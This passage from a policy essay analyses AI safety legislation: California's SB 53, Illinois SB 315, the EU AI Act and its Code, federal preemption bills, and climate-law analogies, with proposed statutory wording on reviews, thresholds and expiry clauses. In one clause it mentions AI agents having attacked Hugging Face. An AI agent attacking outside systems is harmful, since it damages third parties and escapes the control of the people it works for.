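Changing the framework cannot undo an earlier breach. If the company had released the model on 1 March and rewritten the framework the next day, it would still have breached the old version.

A drafter could make it harder to abandon commitments by delaying the effect of any change that weakens them:

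"A modification that removes or weakens a commitment takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it, and does not apply to a model that the developer began testing before that date. The office may shorten this period if the modification reduces risk."

The last sentence is necessary because a developer sometimes has to drop one safeguard to introduce a better one.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a long-term promise can fail without bad faith. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it could not make a more dangerous model adequately safe. Under the new version, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and those that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research on the newest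 models. It also thought a single company could not meet some of the stricter requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

That argument may be correct. If four companies are racing and one stops, the danger from the other three remains. But the same reasoning applies to almost any commitment that puts a company at a disadvantage, and competition was already fierce when Anthropic first made the pledge. A promise that lasts only until competitors catch up gives little protection when people would most want it.

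The change probably did not break SB 53, because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 makes binding. When Anthropic announced that framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic abandoned its pledge openly and gave reasons, and SB 53 would have required no more than that even if the pledge had been in the binding framework. A company's compliance framework is therefore the first place to look for what it has legally promised.

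### Who checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts SB 53 as a first step but calls it "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It argues that without a systematic way to verify compliance, the state will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions, and will catch only the worst cases. It also argues that a company could write a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing", and that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found.

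This last criticism applies to a company that promises very little. The Assembly committee also noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. But the Act does require a framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards, and a developer that promises particular safeguards has to provide them.

Defenders of the law reply that nobody yet knows which standards to write. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on public bodies to verify their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now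 works for the California office that receives reports under SB 53. The contributors therefore know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

The defenders make a good case against writing technical standards into a statute, because a particular test required by a 2025 rule might already be useless. But that case is not a reason to leave unchecked whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. An auditor can compare a framework with the company's records even if the framework changes every year. "Trust but verify" therefore describes Illinois from 2028 better than it describes California today. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers themselves want California to strengthen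 its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### Climate targets in court

Courts have more experience with long-term duties in climate law. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Nobody can prove a breach of that target until then, but the Act also requires a carbon budget for each five-year period, which limits total emissions and is set about 12 years in advance. The responsible minister must prepare policies that he or she believes will meet the budgets, and must report on them to Parliament.

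Friends of the Earth and two other groups used these duties in 2022 to challenge the government's Net Zero Strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 budget. The minister had approved the strategy without seeing what each policy would contribute or how the government would make up the rest. The High Court ruled that he lacked information the law required him to consider, and that the report had told Parliament too little. But the judge rejected the argument that the quantified policies had to deliver all of the cuts.

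The government produced a new plan in March 2023, and the groups sued again. In May 2024 another judge found that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver its full savings, which the evidence did not support, and that officials had not given the minister enough information about the risks to individual policies. The government had to write its plan a third time.

Both judges decided whether a particular person had the right information on a particular day. They could establish this from documents, without predicting emissions in 2035. The weakness is that the claimants' two wins produced only two new plans, which may or may not lead to lower emissions.

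Germany's Constitutional Court went further in March 2021. The federal climate law required emissions to fall 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits until then, but said too little about cuts after 2030. Using a scientific estimate of how much more carbon dioxide Germany could emit, the judges found that the country would use up most of that amount by 2030. Young people would then face drastic restrictions on almost everything that involves burning fuel. The judges held that the law already violated young people's freedom, because by 2030 it would be too late to undo the harm. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent, adding an 88 per cent target for 2040 and moving climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

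The same court rejected the claim that Germany was doing too little overall to meet its duty to protect people from climate change, because the legislature had wide discretion and its measures were not plainly inadequate. The complainants won on how Germany had divided the burden between the present and the future. Published yearly figures made it possible to calculate that division.

In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to set well-being objectives, take all reasonable steps to meet them, and consider long-term needs. When a claimant used the Act to challenge the 2019 closure of a school, Cymer Afan Comprehensive, the judge refused permission for a full hearing. She described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and considered judicial review the wrong way to enforce it. This was one judge's preliminary ruling. A council that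 published no objectives at all would be easier to challenge. Wales relies instead on a Future Generations Commissioner. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way to meet its objectives. It must also publish its response.

| Law | Near-term figure | Required reasons or information | Named decision-maker | Result |
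|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Act | Five-year carbon budgets | Policies and a report to Parliament | The minister | Two plans ruled unlawful |
| German climate law of 2019 | Yearly amounts to 2030, too little afterwards | Not decisive in the case | The legislature | Parliament had to add later targets |
| Welsh Act | Objectives that each body sets itself | A published statement on the objectives | Each public body | No full hearing |

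A named decision-maker was not enough in Wales, where the claimant knew which council to sue. The near-term figures seem to have mattered most, because the British and German judges could compare the government's conduct with them. The reasons the minister had to give then showed whether the minister had made that comparison properly. Three laws are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways.

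They also concern governments, and judges have long experience of checking whether ministers follow statutes. A Dutch case against Shell shows what can happen when a court has to set a company's target. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. In 2024 an appeals court agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but cancelled the order, because it could not derive a specific percentage for one company from the available science. The campaigners then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. A court would have even less basis for deriving an AI developer's maximum annual hazard from general principles, so the legislature has to set the figure or require the developer to set one.

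The EU Code already makes developers forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger. A state could turn that forecast into an interim target:

"At least six months before the earliest date on which the developer expects a model to reach its next capability tier, the developer shall put in place the safeguards that its framework requires for that tier. The officer named in the framework shall review the test results and either certify to the office that the safeguards are in place or explain in writing why they are not."

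If the forecast begins in January 2028 and the office has received neither a certificate nor an explanation by the end of July 2027, the office can prove a breach from the dates alone. A developer could delay the deadline by forecasting a later date, but its past forecasts would eventually show a pattern.

### Suing on behalf of people not yet born

Even a provable breach goes unpunished if nobody with the right to sue does so. An attorney general may be short of staff, friendly with the industry or about to leave office, and the people most affected by a long-term risk may not be born yet.

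Courts disagree about whether anyone can represent people not yet born. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. The German judges in the 2021 case held that unborn people have no individual rights yet, but heard the case because the young complainants would themselves be alive after 2030. In the United States, a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that a court order could remedy. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that young people had shown injuries from climate change but dismissed their case, *Juliana v. United States*, because it did not think judges could order a remedy.

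Legal academics seem more willing than judges to grant standing. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed about 500 of them in English-speaking countries for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). Respondents generally thought the law should protect people in the distant future much more than it does, and saw a reasonable legal basis for granting future generations standing in at least some cases. The survey does not predict what courts will do. Academics who care about future generations may have been more likely to answer, and supporting standing in a questionnaire is easier than deciding what a court should order once someone has it.

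For AI, a legislature may not need to resolve the status of unborn people. Anyone alive today could be a victim of an engineered pathogen, and many organisations would sue on behalf of their living members. But the state laws give them no right to sue and leave even the simplest breaches to the attorney general.

US environmental law offers a limited alternative. Under the Clean Air Act, private citizens can generally sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit after giving the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice. They cannot start a separate case if the authorities have already brought one and are pursuing it diligently. A state AI law could copy this for process duties only, allowing any resident to ask a state court to order a developer to publish a missing report or carry out a promised test. Developers would fear lawsuits from competitors and campaigners, with some reason.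 The legislature could limit that danger by barring damages and letting only the attorney general bring cases about whether a risk is acceptable.

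## Scheduling review, amendment and expiry

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years. It also lets citizens sue the agency for missing that deadline, and campaigners have done so repeatedly. AI laws need reviews at least as much, because their figures go out of date faster. A review date does not change a rule by itself, so drafters also have to decide who can change the rule and what happens if nobody acts.

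| Method | Trigger | Who acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with recommendations | A date | An agency advises and the legislature decides | The old rule continues |
| Delegated power to amend | A date, or the agency's own judgement | The agency | The old rule continues |
| Automatic adjustment | A formula | Nobody needs to | The rule changes anyway |
| Expiry clause | A date | The legislature has to renew the rule | The rule ends |
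| Review after an event | An accident, or a count that passes a set number | An agency or the legislature | The old rule continues |

### California's yearly review

SB 53 relies mainly on recommendations. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year, but only on the three definitions that decide who the law covers, not on the law's intervals or deadlines.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, in the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed, and the department seems not to have published the report early. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public comments, which was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The department can still consider the attack, because it must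 assess "recent evidence", but the public could not comment on what the attack means for the definitions. The Office of Emergency Services owes its first yearly report on critical safety incidents on the same day, so the department may have to write its advice without it. Making the incident report due three months earlier would solve this.

The factors that the California Legislature requires the department to consider include federal and international thresholds, how simple a definition is, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The list does not include how dangerous the models below the threshold have become. The department's task is to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier", so a model could drop out of the definition once newer ones overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

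The department has to decide how to count computing power when a company adapts somebody else's model. Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If the original training counts towards the total, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, companies could sell products close to the frontier without being covered. Lawfare suggests counting the original training but narrowing the definition of "frontier developer".

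Lawfare also wrongly writes that the department "can update" the definition, when it can only recommend changes. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the law as "designed to evolve", which is too optimistic. If the department recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the change takes effect on 1 January 2028. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow eightfold over that year.

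California has twice considered a faster method. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators replaced it with the department's recommendations to reduce opposition. A reasonable argument for this choice is that deciding which companies the state regulates is a political question, and an agency under pressure could use the power to exempt companies as easily as to add them.

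### How a compute threshold ages

Unlike California, the EU lets its executive, the Commission, amend its compute threshold. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block an amendment. The Commission's power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless either body objects.

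The threshold soon began to look too low. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code wrote that they had assumed the duties would bind about 5 to 15 providers. They warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which would still be only one person for every two models if there were 200.

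A fixed threshold gradually covers too many harmless models, which is a reason to raise it, but it also misses more of the dangerous ones as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying well below California's threshold.

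The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The chairs also suggested basing thresholds on capabilities, limiting enforcement priorities to risks specific to frontier models, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

A formula could update the threshold automatically. Kumar and Manning found that if the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But companies may keep the size of their largest run secret, and a model could stop being covered while it is still dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help someone make a pathogen. If a competitor then trains one with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered. A formula therefore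 needs an exception that keeps models covered if tests have already shown they have dangerous capabilities.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, even though those advances are the best reason to lower it. Any increase would need at least 180 days' notice.

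Article 112 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses once a year, evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission then proposes amendments "if necessary", which take effect only if Parliament and the Council pass them.

The EU Code is easier to change because it is not legislation. The chairs wanted providers to know when the rules would change, so they asked for updates about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027, with emergency updates only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Because two years is a long time in this field, they also asked the AI Office to issue guidance between updates. They complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking advances in frontier AI. This may be improving. Uuk (2026) reports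 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to two advisory bodies in November.

The chairs' assumption would make a good trigger for a review. If the law required a review within three months of the number of covered providers passing 15, the Commission would not have to wait for a scheduled date or first decide that the threshold was out of date.

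### What a late start leaves out

A legislature also sets a time frame when it chooses the date a duty begins. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 but delayed its framework and audit requirements until January 2028, almost 18 months later. The delay gives auditors time to hire people who understand frontier models and the state time to prepare. California already requires frameworks from the same companies, so the delay mainly postpones the audits. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow more than twentyfold before any developer had to hire an auditor.

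The EU's 2026 amendments postponed most duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The duties on stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the dates for the systemic-risk duties on providers of the most advanced models.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Without them, a company has to guess what the law means by an accurate or robust system, and may spend money on the wrong safeguards. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the two new dates. This would have tied the start to the reason for the delay. But unlike a fixed date, it would also have given companies a reason to slow down the standards,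 which their own experts help write.

Some systems sold during a delay may remain exempt permanently. Under the Act's 2024 text, the duties apply to a high-risk system sold before the start date only if its design is significantly changed afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. If the postponed rules work the same way, a recruitment system sold in November 2027 could stay outside them for years. The Act is stricter with general-purpose models, giving those already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Any law with a late start should likewise set a date by which products already on the market must comply.

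### Rules that end unless someone renews them

SB 53 has no expiry clause, but one federal proposal included one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), independent organisations would have audited developers twice a year, but the sections containing the developers' main duties would have expired after three years. Each developer would therefore have had at most six scheduled audits, plus any that the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested.

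The law professor Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for expiry clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that legislatures should usually prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. A temporary law lets legislatures act before they know much and decide again once they have better information. Opponents may also accept a temporary law when they would block a permanent one.

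In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás defends expiry clauses and experimental rules for fast-changing technologies, as long as someone evaluates the law before it ends. Critics say that temporary laws leave people unsure of their obligations. She replies that a law with a published end date is more predictable than a permanent law that the legislature may amend at any time.

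Expiry can force a reluctant legislature to reconsider a law. In 2015, when surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were about to lapse, Congress ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records as part of the renewal. It might not have done so without the deadline.

A useful temporary law can expire because nobody manages to renew it. For more than a decade, US rules required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but one senator objected to a quick vote and they expired. Inspectors lost the power to enter the plants. An AI company that disliked a temporary law would similarly only need to delay the vote to renew it.

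Gersen's argument about information is also weaker for rare catastrophes. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual hazards above about 63 per cent, by the calculation that gave 26 per cent for ten years. A legislature would know more about the cost of the audits by then, but hardly more about the risk of catastrophe. A company is also less likely to spend 18 months building defences for a duty that may end soon after it finishes them.

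Expiry works better for powers that would be dangerous if they continued by default. Stopping a company's work, for example, is drastic enough that the government should have to keep justifying it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order served on 1 March would lapse by 15 April. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order on 10 April, that order would lapse on 9 July unless the Secretary renewed it by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each renewal would last at most 90 days.

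A drafter could also attach the expiry date to an exemption and leave the duty permanent. For example, California developers' right to choose "another reasonable schedule" could expire in 2029 unless the Legislature renewed it. Developers who wanted to keep the exemption would then have to show that it worked.

### Do scheduled reviews change rules?

Planned adaptation is the usual name for rules designed to change as knowledge improves. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term for programmes that both produce new knowledge and revise their rules in response. They found few examples in American environmental, health and safety regulation. The air-quality limits are one of the best, because the government funds research into what pollution does to people and the five-yearly reviews must take the results into account.

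Those reviews have changed some rules. The EPA first limited particles in the air in 1971 and revised the limits in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024. But ten years passed between the first two revisions, and the agency finished the 1997 revision only after a court set a deadline. The main limit on carbon monoxide has stayed the same since 1971, which may be right, because a review can find that a rule still works.

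The evidence from other agencies is less encouraging. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office looked at more than 1,300 reviews by nine federal agencies. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to action more often. This suggests that setting a review date achieves little by itself, but it does not prove that compulsory reviews are useless. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are wrong, and a compulsory review may reassure people that a rule is sound.

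The largest change to the AI Act so far, the postponement of the high-risk duties, was also made outside the Act's review schedule. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law in less than a year. Legislators can act quickly under enough pressure, and here the pressure was to delay the duties.

SB 53 has half of planned adaptation. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers see it as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and the incident reports and summaries should do that. But nobody has to use this evidence to reconsider the intervals and deadlines. A statute could add the other half like this:

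"The office shall review every threshold, reporting interval and deadline in this chapter once a year and within 60 days of a critical safety incident that causes a death. It may by regulation set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and may halve or double any interval or deadline. The existing figures remain in force until the office changes them."

The limits leave the main political choices with the legislature. A court could order the office to carry out a review it had missed, but not to reach a particular result.

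### How Congress could displace the state laws

This planning would be wasted if Congress overrode the state laws. Proposals to do so have varied widely in how long they would bind the states.

| Proposal | Date | Limit on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, July 2025 | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | June 2026 | 3 years |
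| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the June draft. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that companies would use the draft to challenge state measures in court and have them struck down. Utah representative Doug Fiefia was one of the signatories. Keith reports that he criticised a three-year limit in the FRONTIER Act, but that limit comes from the June draft.

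The FRONTIER Act's bar on state duties could last much longer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no end date for the bar and names the three state laws as its targets. But the bar applies to "new substantive obligations", so it is not entirely clear whether it covers duties already in force.

The strongest argument for a single federal rule is the cost of complying with many different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and consists mostly of extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, very few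 of which deal with catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in several ways than the state laws it would displace. The theft of a model's parameters would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would count as large with revenue of just over $50 million in that time. But if the federal rules became outdated, states could no longer make up for them with their own. The framework duty would also start only a year after enactment. If the bar on state duties applied immediately, there might be no legal requirement to have a framework during that year, so any override of state law should begin on the same day as the federal duty.

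Trahan's revision would keep stricter state laws, but courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose a state requires reports within 15 days but covers near misses, while a federal law requires reports within 72 hours but covers only injuries. Neither law is stricter overall, so the bill should require courts to compare them one provision at a time. The state's wider definition would then remain in force with the shorter federal deadline.

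None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral to committee on 23 July and early September 2026. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, and may add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A federal law will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans could require a stronger bar on state laws in return.

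The administration can also discourage state laws without a federal statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

SB 53 avoids duplicate duties in a gentler way. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rule then meets the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with that rule, and violates state law if it doesn't comply. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation. However, the federal rule need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports from the companies it regulates. Requiring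 developers to send the state a copy of each federal report would solve this.
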